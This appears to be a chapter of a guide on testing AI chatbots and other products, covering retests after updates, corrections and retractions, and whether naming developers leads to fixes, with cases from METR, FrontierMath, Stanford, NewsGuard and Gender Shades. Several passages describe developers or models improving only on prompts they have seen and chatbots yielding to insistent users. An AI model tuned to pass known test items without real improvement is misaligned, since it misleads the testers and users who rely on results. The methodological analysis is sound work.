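The pharmacists also need to test version 3.2, using their original wordings and some new ones. They probably can't rerun 3.1 under the same conditions. Security testers have had this problem for years with products that depend on remote servers. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) says testers can't "freeze" such products or rerun them in identical conditions. When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds can change as well as the model. The pharmacists should therefore say when they tested each version, and not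 attribute the whole difference to Corvane's update.

What they publish depends on the new result:

| Result for version 3.2 | What to publish |
|---|---|
| It fails about as often | Lead with 3.2, and report that the failure survived the update |
| It fails much less often, but some customers still use 3.1 | Warn those customers, name 3.1 in the headline and give the better result for 3.2 |
| It rarely fails, and nobody can use 3.1 any more | Report a past failure, state the improvement prominently and tell patients that earlier answers may have been wrong |

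NewsGuard rightly argues that a different result weeks later isn't evidence that the original audit was flawed, but a reader choosing a chatbot today needs to know about the current version. If the pharmacists can't test 3.2 before publication, they should put the number of the version they tested in the headline and say in the first paragraph that Corvane has since replaced that version.

A short postponement is reasonable here because Corvane has made a specific claim that the pharmacists can check. But they should postpone only once, or a developer with frequent updates could put off publication forever. If Corvane releases version 3.3 while the pharmacists are still marking the new answers, they should publish the results for 3.1 and 3.2 with their dates and leave 3.3 for another test.

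## Correcting and retracting published results

Testers sometimes publish errors even after checking their work and hearing from the developer. Competitors, customers and other researchers first see the report on publication day, and some of them know things the tester didn't. When one of them finds a mistake, the tester must either correct part of the result or retract all of it. The choice depends mainly on the kind of error and on whether the tester can fix it from saved evidence.

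### Kinds of error

| Error | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong product or version | A tester judges a company's main research tool by testing a more limited one | Test the right product, and keep the old result under the name of the product it describes |
| Faulty test items | The answer key to a maths problem is wrong | Correct or remove the item, then rescore every model |
| Wrong marking | A marker fails an answer that did mention the risk of bleeding | Re-mark every model's responses |
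| Unsuitable settings | A security product runs with its protection switched off | Withdraw the result and run the test again |
| Arithmetic or statistics | A mistake in a formula shifts the scores | Recalculate from the saved data |
| Overstated conclusion | A report claims that a model can work alone for two hours, when the tester measured tasks that take a person two hours | Keep the data and rewrite the claim |

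A tester who saved everything can correct marking and arithmetic errors within days. Testing the wrong product or using the wrong settings is more serious, because the tester can't correct the result from the saved responses and has to rerun the test. By the time anyone notices the error, the developer may have withdrawn the model.

Readers can overstate a conclusion even when the tester was careful. METR (2026) published a note by one of its time-horizon paper's main authors, who thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. METR had no error to correct, but a clarification was still useful.

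A correct result can also become outdated. If version 3.1 of Corvane's assistant failed 14% of the time in May and version 3.2 fails 3% in July, the May finding is still true of version 3.1. The pharmacists should add a dated note with the new figure. If they called it a correction, Corvane could tell customers that the pharmacists had admitted a mistake.

Improving a test also differs from correcting an error. In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Some scores changed as a result, and METR offers the old and new series under separate names on its results page.

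### Stanford's test of legal research tools

In May 2024, Stanford researchers published *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a test of AI tools that answer lawyers' questions. It covered products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two large legal publishers. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

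LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports the study's first results. The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately, while the Thomson Reuters tool answered only 18% accurately and refused or gave an incomplete answer to 62%.

But the two products weren't comparable. Lexis+ AI is a general legal research tool. The researchers had compared it with Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on a collection of guides, templates and checklists. Thomson Reuters objected that this tool wasn't meant for researching case law, and that the researchers should have tested AI-Assisted Research in Westlaw, its main legal database. A law firm's knowledge manager put one of the study's trick questions to the Westlaw tool, which identified the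 false premise that Ask Practical Law AI had missed.

The researchers had acknowledged that Practical Law was "a more limited product". Daniel Ho, one of them, said they had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool and hadn't received it. That is a good reason for leaving Westlaw out, but not for treating Practical Law as a substitute. They had also quoted a Westlaw executive's claim that hallucinations fell "to nearly zero", without saying that he was talking about the product they hadn't tested.

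Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access soon after the criticism began. TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI* dates the revised study to 30 May. The Westlaw tool answered 42% of queries accurately and hallucinated on 33%, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Lexis+ AI still had an accuracy rate of 65% and a hallucination rate of 17%.

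Thomson Reuters therefore got a better accuracy score and a worse hallucination rate, probably both because the Westlaw tool attempted far more questions. Excluding refusals and incomplete answers, about 44% of its answers were hallucinations, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI. In the first version, Practical Law had also hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI on the questions it answered. The relative quality of the two companies' answers hardly changed, but the accuracy gap between them fell from 47 percentage points to 23.

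Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer that its tool was about 90% accurate (*Thomson Reuters*, 2024). The company may have used easier questions or a narrower definition of error, but nobody can tell without seeing its test.

LexisNexis complained instead that the researchers never contacted it, and that it had released a better version in late April, after their tests. The researchers had noted the new release themselves, so their result was outdated rather than wrong. But the revised study apparently set the old Lexis+ AI results beside a newer test of Westlaw, whose maker had objected to the choice of product, without testing the upgraded Lexis+ AI.

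### METR's statistical error

METR corrected its time horizons on 3 March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' scores by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR didn't have to retest any models, because the mistake was in the curve it fitted to the results.

METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

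1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon, at which the chance is one-half, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the values of *h* and *β* that best fitted each model's results. But its software also applied a penalty for large values of *β*. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and often use it to prevent extreme estimates. Here it made every curve slightly too flat.

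Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If *β* is 1, its horizon is eight hours. If the penalty reduces *β* to 0.9, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the estimate rises to about 9.3 hours. This is roughly what happened to the strongest models, whose horizons lie near the upper end of METR's range of tasks. The weakest models' horizons were underestimated, because most of the tasks were longer than their horizons and a flatter curve reached 50% at too short a task length.

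The error was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported, which often extends to a factor of two in either direction. But unlike random uncertainty, the error consistently favoured newer models. It raised the newest models' scores and tended to lower the oldest models' scores, so progress looked slightly faster than it was.

METR also tried other defensible methods, and some changed the results more than the error had. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from just under 12 hours to about seven. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on those tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

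These alternatives don't call for a correction, because METR had no clear reason to think its own choice was wrong. The penalty, by contrast, was a mistake because METR had no good reason to apply it. When critics point to a method that gives a different answer, a tester can publish the range of results without admitting an error.

### FrontierMath's faulty problems

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. When Epoch AI had experts re-check a random sample, they found errors in about one problem in 20. In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the whole set with the help of AI and found far more errors.

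Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning on 11 May that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. It released the corrected set on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

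The models' rankings stayed similar, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were "higher across the board", as we would expect if correct answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. Suppose two models can solve 80% and 40% of the problems, but the key is wrong for 42% of them. If the errors are spread evenly, the models will score about 46% and 23%. The better model still comes first, but both scores are far too low and the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 23.

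A report on named failures is more vulnerable to answer-key errors than a ranking is, because its readers care about the failure rate itself. With those answer keys, a tester would report that the better model failed 54% of the problems when it really failed 20%.

The corrections' exact effect on any one model's score is hard to determine. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a consultancy, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the 50 hardest problems before the revision and 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The first score amounts to about 18 problems. If GPT-5.5 had solved those again, plus all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored about 70% on the 43 that remained. The corrections can therefore explain nearly all of the rise only if the model solved practically every corrected problem. As the consultancy notes, the scores come from different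 dates and have wide margins of error, so some of the difference may have another cause.

The errors also affected conclusions that Epoch AI had drawn from the old set. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed that 10% of the problems had errors, which Epoch AI considered conservative, and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for current models. With errors in 42% of the problems, faulty questions could account for that whole 20%. Testers who correct a dataset should therefore look for work that relied on the old version, starting with their own.

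OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so a revision that raises every score may look suspicious. Epoch AI discloses this conflict of interest and keeps the old version available. But only 12 problems are public, so outsiders cannot check most of the corrections.

### Consumer Reports and the infant car seats

On 4 January 2007, Consumer Reports wrote that 10 of 12 infant car seats gave poor protection in simulated crashes. Most "failed disastrously" at speeds as low as 35 miles per hour, according to the report as quoted by CBS News. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, was alarmed, so it bought 11 of the seats and repeated the test as the magazine had described it. NHTSA's head, Nicole Nason, told KPBS (2007) that the results were very different.

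The magazine had tried to simulate a car being hit from the side at 38 miles per hour. A struck car moves sideways more slowly than the car that hits it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2007) explained that the sled carrying the seat should have reached only 18 or 19 miles per hour. The outside laboratory that ran the test accelerated the sled to about twice that speed, equivalent to a crash at 70 to 80 miles per hour, apparently because it used the striking car's speed for the sled.

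Consumer Reports (2007) withdrew the report on 18 January, within two days of hearing from NHTSA, without waiting to find out exactly what had gone wrong. This was the right decision, because parents were choosing car seats based on the report, and a couple of months' delay could have put children at risk.

According to *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007), a press release carried by The Auto Channel, the magazine then sent letters and emails to nearly six million subscribers and hired a former NHTSA research director and a former head of an insurers' crash-testing institute to investigate. The two investigators blamed the error mainly on the magazine's decision to develop the test without consulting many other experts. The magazine's policy had long been to limit contact with government and industry to protect its independence.

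Consumer Reports promised to consult experts more often, disclose its use of outside laboratories, and check unusual findings more carefully. It didn't promise to show manufacturers its results. Its president, Jim Guest, told The Honolulu Advertiser that the magazine could take advice on methods without sharing results in advance. But the manufacturers might have noticed the impossible speed if the magazine had shown them the crash data before publication.

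In January, Consumer Reports said it would publish a new report after more tests. By May, it had decided to run no more side-impact simulations until experts agreed on how to do them. It also withdrew its request to recall one seat, after regulators disputed how it had tested that seat against the existing safety standard.

### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

NSS Labs, a commercial tester of security products, took more than two years to retract a result it had known was incomplete. CrowdStrike, a security company, hired NSS in 2016 to test its Falcon software privately, then ended the arrangement because it thought the tests were poor. For example, NSS had classed legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS then bought Falcon through a reseller and included it in a public test, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019).

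CrowdStrike sued in February 2017 and asked a court to stop NSS from publishing its report. The judge found that NSS hadn't broken either of the contracts CrowdStrike relied on. The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017) reported that the judge also found the report wouldn't reveal trade secrets, because NSS had tested the product from the outside. The court refused to block the report, and NSS published it.

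Falcon scored 74.17%, while three of its newer competitors scored above 99%, according to SecurityWeek. NSS warned readers that Falcon's rating "may have been different had it completed the test". But many people who saw the scores would have missed the warning, and reporting the score to two decimal places made an unfinished result look precise. NSS should have left the score blank and explained why.

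In May 2019, as part of a confidential settlement, NSS retracted the result and apologised. It admitted that the test was incomplete and that it had not properly enabled the Falcon features that block attacks. An AI tester would make a similar mistake by switching off a chatbot's filters and reporting the result as the public product's failure rate.

The retraction gives a specific technical reason, which makes it fairly credible. But readers can't see the terms of the settlement, so they can't tell whether NSS had changed its mind about the evidence or wanted to end an expensive lawsuit. The retraction would have been more convincing if NSS had also released the configuration records.

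In September 2018, NSS filed its own lawsuit, accusing CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO of conspiring to avoid independent testing. Vendors had helped to write AMTSO's standard. The settlement removed CrowdStrike from the case. TechTarget reported that a judge dismissed the claims in August 2019, partly because NSS hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market. NSS could have amended its complaint but dropped the case that December, as NSS Labs (2019) announced. The lawsuit did not establish whether vendors had treated NSS fairly.

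### Correcting only the results that someone disputes

A correction can be accurate and still make a comparison less fair. Suppose a tester collects 200 responses from Corvane's assistant and marks 60 (30%) as failures. Corvane contests 20 of the 60. A second marker, who doesn't know the original marks, overturns 12 of those, which leaves 48 failures (24%).

Suppose a competitor's assistant had 54 failures in 200 responses, or 27%, and its developer never complained. Corvane's failure rate was higher than the competitor's until the correction brought it below 27%.

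To see what a full re-marking might show, suppose it would overturn 20% of all the failures and find that 5% of the passes should have been failures. If a model has *F* marked failures and *P* passes, the expected number of failures after re-marking is

0.80 × *F* + 0.05 × *P*

| | Corvane | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Original marks | 60 (30%) | 54 (27%) |
| Re-marking only what Corvane contested | 48 (24%) | 54 (27%) |
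| Re-marking everything | 55 (27.5%) | About 50 (25%) |

A full re-marking puts the competitor ahead again. With only 200 responses each, none of these gaps is statistically significant, but a newspaper might still print the ranking.

The second marker overturned 60% of the marks Corvane contested, but that rate can't be applied to the other 40 failures, because Corvane presumably contested the marks that looked weakest. Corvane therefore couldn't use it to argue that its failure rate should be cut to 12%. Re-marking a random sample of the 40 would give a fair estimate of how many are wrong.

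The second marker also shouldn't know which responses a developer contested, because someone who receives a batch of 20 complaints will expect to find mistakes. The tester can mix the contested responses with uncontested ones from every model, including passes, and remove the product names. If there are too many responses to re-mark them all, the tester can take random samples of passes and failures from each model and publish the estimated rates with margins of error.

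### What to put in a correction

Suppose the pharmacists discover two weeks after publication that one of their markers misunderstood the rules. They could put this at the top of the original page:

> Correction, 4 June 2026. Corvane Assistant 3.1 failed in 78 of 600 responses (13%), not 84 (14%) as we originally reported. One marker had failed nine responses that warned of bleeding and passed three that did not. Two people who had not seen the original marks have re-marked all 600 responses. The two worst wordings still produced 59 failures in 100 trials, so our warning to patients has not changed. The original version remains available through the link below, and we have written to the three newspapers that quoted the old figure.

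The notice belongs on the original page because that is where old links and search results lead. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has a log with this entry for 3 March: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Anyone reading only that line would not learn how much the measurements had changed. METR published a full explanation 17 days later, with a chart comparing the old and new estimates. It could have put the 20% figure and a link in the log.

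Readers also need to know what caused the error, so they can judge whether it might affect the tester's other reports. The effect on the conclusion matters even more. A change from 14% to 13% is trivial, but a change from 24% to 27% could reverse a ranking. If the tester doesn't yet know the effect, it can post a warning first, as Epoch AI did a month before it released the corrected problems.

The tester should keep the old version available, clearly marked as superseded. Without it, outsiders can't check what changed, and people who cited the old figure may look as if they invented it. If a report could hurt someone who acts on it, the tester should instead replace the findings with a prominent withdrawal notice and archive the original.

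Deciding in advance when to retract is also worthwhile. A tester could commit to retracting a result if it can't establish which product or settings it tested, or if the corrected evidence no longer supports the headline, and to correcting any other errors. Under this rule, Consumer Reports and NSS would have had to retract, while METR could correct its estimates. Stanford's researchers could keep their Practical Law result but would have to withdraw the comparison between the companies until they had tested Westlaw.

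A rule based on the share of faulty items would be simpler but would often give the wrong answer. Errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems barely changed the rankings, while a single wrong setting ruined the car-seat test. The weakness of a rule based on the headline is that testers must judge their own conclusions and will be reluctant to admit that one no longer holds. In serious cases they could ask an outsider to decide, much as Consumer Reports brought in two experts.

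### How far corrections reach

The car seat case provides the best evidence of these cases. Uri Simonsohn, a researcher at the Wharton business school, studied 5,471 online auctions held before, during and after the two weeks when people believed the faulty ratings. His paper, *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports*, shows that buyers responded to the ratings and promptly stopped after the retraction.

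According to Knowledge at Wharton, Simonsohn looked at six seat models that the magazine had rated in both 2005 and 2007. For each place a seat rose or fell in the ratings, its average price rose or fell by three percentage points. After the retraction, prices almost immediately returned to their earlier levels, except for an Evenflo seat that had also failed the standard test at 30 miles per hour. This suggests that buyers knew which findings the magazine had retracted.

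This is encouraging, but the retraction had unusual advantages. A database of local newspapers contained 118 stories about it, compared with 51 about the original report. A famous magazine's mistake is news in itself, and parents shopping for a car seat have good reason to look for the latest advice. Few newspapers would run a story about a small charity correcting a figure from 14% to 13%. Auction prices also can't show what happened to parents who had already thrown away a good seat.

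Laboratory studies have generally found that people keep using false information after learning it is wrong. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, warn that repeating a false claim to debunk it can make people more likely to believe it later. Psychologists have since disputed how often this happens. Schwarz and colleagues recommend making the truth as easy to take in as possible, which is sensible either way. The pharmacists' headline should therefore give the correct figure, and the notice can mention the old figure once.

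People who repeated the original claim may not see the correction. Stanford's spokespeople emailed at least one outlet that had covered the first study, Artificial Lawyer, which then published *Stanford HAI Tests Westlaw, But The GenAI Results Look Worse!* (2024). LexisNexis had also used the first version's results in an announcement, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which said that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters' product. That was true of Practical Law, but the ratio was only about one and a half against the Westlaw tool, so a lawyer who saw only the announcement would overestimate the gap.

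Retellings can also introduce new errors. Knowledge at Wharton's article on the car seats says that NHTSA ran the faulty crash tests, when in fact NHTSA exposed the fault. A tester should send outlets a short statement they can copy, then search for the old figure a month later and write again to anyone still using it.

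## Checking whether the developer changed

A developer that receives a failure report may fix the underlying weakness, fix only the examples in the report, or do nothing. Its model may also improve for unrelated reasons, because developers replace their models every few months. A tester who wants to know whether a report had any effect has to test the developer's models again.

### Designing the retest

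The obvious retest is to run the original prompts on the same product again. Users can learn from this whether the reported failure is still there, but not whether the developer fixed anything beyond the prompts it had seen.

Unseen prompts avoid this problem, but only if the tester has an earlier result to compare them with. The tester should run two sets of prompts in the first test, publish one and keep the other private. Suppose the pharmacists did this in May with twelve extra wordings of the warfarin question, then repeated both sets in November. They also tried the private set on a competitor's assistant, which their report didn't name.

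| | May | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane, published wordings | 14% | 3% | −11 points |
| Corvane, private wordings | 12% | 9% | −3 points |
| Unnamed competitor, private wordings | 11% | 9% | −2 points |

Someone who saw only the published wordings would think that Corvane had nearly solved the problem. The private ones suggest that most of the gain was limited to prompts Corvane could read. The competitor also improved by two points without any bad publicity, so some of Corvane's remaining three points may be ordinary progress. Economists call this comparison "difference in differences":

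effect = (*T*after − *T*before) − (*C*after − *C*before)

where *T* is the named company's failure rate and *C* is the unnamed company's. On the private wordings, the effect is (9 − 12) − (9 − 11), or a fall of one point, which is far too small to distinguish from chance with twelve wordings.

The method assumes that both companies would have improved equally without the report, which is hard to check. If the competitor read the report and repaired its own assistant, the estimate is too low.

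The answers of a chatbot that searches the web can also change because the web has changed. NPR reports that Morgan Wack and other researchers found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. A chatbot could therefore do better on a retest of old false claims because journalists wrote about them. But some of the chatbots that Full Fact tested still gave misinformation after it had published its fact checks. If the developer still offers the old version to business customers, the tester can run the old and new versions on the same day, so that both search the same web.

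The marking can also change between tests, even if the rules stay the same, because people get stricter or more lenient with practice. The tester can mix some of the old responses with the new ones, remove the dates, and have the same people mark them all.

Testers should be especially careful if they named only the worst product. Suppose ten chatbots all have a true failure rate of 35%, and each answers 30 independent prompts. The highest failure rate measured among the ten will be about 48% on average. That chatbot's measured rate will probably be close to 35% in the next test, and a tester who named only that chatbot might credit the report with a 13-point improvement that never happened.

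A retest also needs follow-up questions. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined, but four listed candidates when the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again. If Corvane responded to the pharmacists by telling its assistant to refuse questions about drug combinations, a retest that asked each question only once might find no failures, even though a patient who insisted could still get a dangerous answer.

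### The Gender Shades follow-up

Gender Shades is one of the few named tests that researchers later repeated on both the named products and comparable ones. The original audit, in May 2017, measured how often software misjudged people's gender from photographs. It used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to balance men and women, and lighter and darker skin, more evenly than earlier collections did.

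Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They retested the three target companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (Face++), and added two non-target companies, Amazon and the small face-recognition firm Kairos. The "error gap" in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Days from private notice to new version | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Error gap, 2018 |
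|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 189 | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 190 | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon (non-target) | Does not apply | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 points |
| Kairos (non-target) | Does not apply | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 points |

All three targets improved most on darker-skinned women, the group that Gender Shades had found they served worst. Their error rates for these women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points, but they were already very low.

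Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so their error gaps equal their error rates for darker-skinned women, 31.4% and 22.5% respectively. In 2018, both companies did worse than every target, and their results were much closer to the targets' results from the year before.

### How much of the improvement was due to naming

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the difference-in-differences formula lacks their results for that year. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how quickly these non-target products were improving. Amazon may have improved as fast as the target products, but from a worse starting point.

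Ordinary progress across the industry could explain some of the targets' improvement, but probably not all of it. The smallest improvement on darker-skinned women among the targets was IBM's 17.7 percentage points. If Amazon had improved by that much, its error rate in 2017 would have been about 49%, about the same as guessing at random, and Kairos's would have been about 40%. Both rates are higher than that of IBM, the worst of the three targets in 2017, at about 35%.

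Five companies is a very small sample, and they weren't assigned to the two groups at random. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the first three partly for their market share. The follow-up added Amazon after news that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had taken a public interest in the study. A small company like Kairos may have had less money for improvements, though this can't explain Amazon's result. Kairos may also have improved because of the bad publicity for its competitors, which would make naming look less effective than it was.

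The companies could also have improved on the test without improving as much on other faces. The original paper gave enough information for anyone to assemble a similar set of photographs, as IBM did, so a company could have trained its software on the same politicians. Testing the software on a second balanced set of photographs, of people who aren't politicians, would have shown how much it had improved on other faces.

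Progress on guessing gender doesn't prove progress on other tasks. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 face-recognition algorithms. When the task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

### Private notice or public names

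The 66, 189 and 190 days are counted from 19 December 2017, when the auditors privately sent the companies a draft. By that count, IBM's new version dates from 23 February 2018, the day before Buolamwini presented the study together with IBM's updated results, and Microsoft's dates from 26 June, the day the company announced its improvements.

The delays are 14, 137 and 138 days if counted from 9 February, when The New York Times named the companies. Two weeks is little time to retrain, test and release face-analysis software, so IBM almost certainly began before the newspaper named it. Private notice therefore deserves some of the credit in IBM's case. But the auditors had also told the companies when the study would come out, which gave IBM an obvious reason to have better results ready by then. The follow-up can't separate the effect of the private report from that of expected publicity.

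Microsoft and Face++ released their new versions more than four months after the article, so any or all of the notice, the publicity and pressure from IBM's earlier release may have contributed to their improvements. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once helped, because none would want to be the only one that hadn't improved. This is plausible, but the study didn't include a company named alone for comparison.

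The delays also affect when to retest. If the auditors had gone back in May 2018, they would have found a new version only at IBM and might have concluded that the other two companies had ignored them. Retesting after a month and again after six or nine months would give a fairer picture, and a third retest after a year would catch failures that come back.

Besides changing their software, Microsoft created an internal committee on AI ethics in March 2018, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency in May. Such steps are easy to announce but hard to evaluate. To address the shortcomings the audit had found, IBM also built a large collection of face photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them. Fixing one failure can harm someone else, so testers who check for a fix should also examine how the company made it, where they can.

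### What NewsGuard's first year of results can show

NewsGuard has tested chatbots regularly since July 2024, but its results need careful reading as evidence of whether naming works, because chatbots also change for other reasons. False answers rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes this to chatbots' adoption of live web search.

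Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how harmful a refusal is compared with a false answer. If a refusal does *v* times as much harm, the harm from 100 prompts was 18 + 31*v* in August 2024 and 35 in August 2025. The two are equal when *v* is about 0.55. So the chatbots got worse if a refusal is less than half as bad as a false answer, which seems reasonable for questions about rumours in the news. But a person who needs an answer urgently might prefer the 2025 chatbots, which answered correctly 65% of the time instead of 51%.

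The choice of months matters at least as much. The last column of this table shows false answers as a share of the prompts the chatbots didn't refuse.

| Month | False answers | Refusals | Combined | False answers, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 59% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 49% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 62% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 42% | 35% |
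| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 25% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

The false-answer rate was unusually low in August 2024. It had been 30% in the first audit, in July 2024, as IDM reported. NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a rate above 40%. If NewsGuard had compared July with July, it could have reported that false answers had fallen by a third.

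Much of the variation probably comes from the news, because each audit uses ten new false claims. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) says that month's good result may reflect a period with little breaking news. In June, by contrast, false stories had spread before chatbots could find fact checks of them. A hard claim can mislead all the chatbots at once, so testing more chatbots doesn't average out this variation.

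For a rough calculation, suppose some claims fool most chatbots and others fool hardly any, so that the failure rate varies between claims with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average over ten claims would then have a standard error of about 8 points, and the difference between two months would have a standard error of about 11. The rise of 17 points would be only about one and a half times that, which isn't statistically significant. The 25-point figure is an assumption, but the jump from 20% to 35% in a single month suggests that it is roughly right.

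The fall in refusals is much easier to believe because it continued through most of the series and has an obvious cause, whereas false answers went up and down with no clear trend.

Major updates didn't reliably lower the combined failure rate either. NewsGuard's *April 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a rate of 41.51%, the same as March's, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released significant updates in April. An exact match is partly coincidence when the claims tested are different. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that ordinary progress in AI will reduce every kind of failure.

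### After NewsGuard named the chatbots

NewsGuard gave the companies some of this information privately before it published their names. In June 2025, NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) offered the named version to anyone who worked at an AI company. The combined failure rate then fell from 40% in June to 25% in July, before rising to 35% in August. The July drop doesn't show that the private reports worked, because other swings in the series were at least as large.

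The scores of individual chatbots before September 2025 give some idea of how they changed when they weren't publicly named. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's false-answer rate rose from 7% to 17% in a year, while Claude's stayed the same. Mistral's stayed at 37%, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, but a year later it repeated almost half of them. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so Gemini's change amounts to only three answers, but Perplexity's is too large to be explained by chance in a few answers.

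Outsiders couldn't have worked this out at the time. In July 2024, the worst chatbot repeated 70% of the false claims and the best repeated 7%, but NewsGuard didn't say which they were.

NewsGuard's first overall result after the naming was for January 2026, when chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time. That was about seven percentage points lower than in August 2025, but the difference is well within the normal variation between months. The January test also included DeepSeek, which was not among the ten chatbots NewsGuard named in 2025. DeepSeek could serve as a non-target company, but a single one would be a weak comparison, particularly because NewsGuard tests different claims each time.

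NPR's test with NewsGuard, which used data from July 2026, looks more encouraging. On average, the chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, compared with 65% in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. But the tests differ in several ways:

- NewsGuard includes prompts from people trying to produce misinformation, and NPR did not.
- NewsGuard uses claims that are spreading that month, while some of NPR's were more than six months old, so fact checks had had time to appear.
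- NPR used only claims spread by Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them.
- NPR tested six chatbots and left out Pi and Perplexity, which had the two worst scores in 2025.

The choice of chatbots accounts for more than half of the apparent improvement from 65% to 75%. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Claude were in both tests, and The Decoder gives 2025 scores for all five. Together they failed on 43 of 150 prompts in August 2025, so they already debunked the claim 71% of the time. The easier prompts could account for the rest of the improvement.

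An election test published in November 2026 is even less comparable, but still a useful warning. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit that studies democracy, put voters' questions to seven named products. NPR reports that about 14% of the answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and about 6% could have caused someone to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

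To measure whether a product has changed, a tester has to test it on the same subject each time. Claude had the best of the eight scores that The Decoder published from NewsGuard's 2025 audit. A poor score a year later on a test about registration deadlines in Michigan would not show that Claude had got much worse, because knowing a deadline is a different task from recognising Russian propaganda.

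### Two other series of named tests

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on disclosure, gives better evidence that companies respond to a named test. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, on the same 100 indicators. Much of the increase came from information that companies made public during the scoring. On average, each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators.

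This is unusually direct evidence, because the companies released the information in response to the index. They might have published some of it anyway, but probably not all of it within those few months. Disclosure is also much easier than repairing a model. A company can gain a point by publishing a document, but doing so won't stop its chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

After that gain, the average score fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. But the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. If the researchers also published a score for only the companies and indicators that appeared in both editions, readers could see how much of the fall was real.

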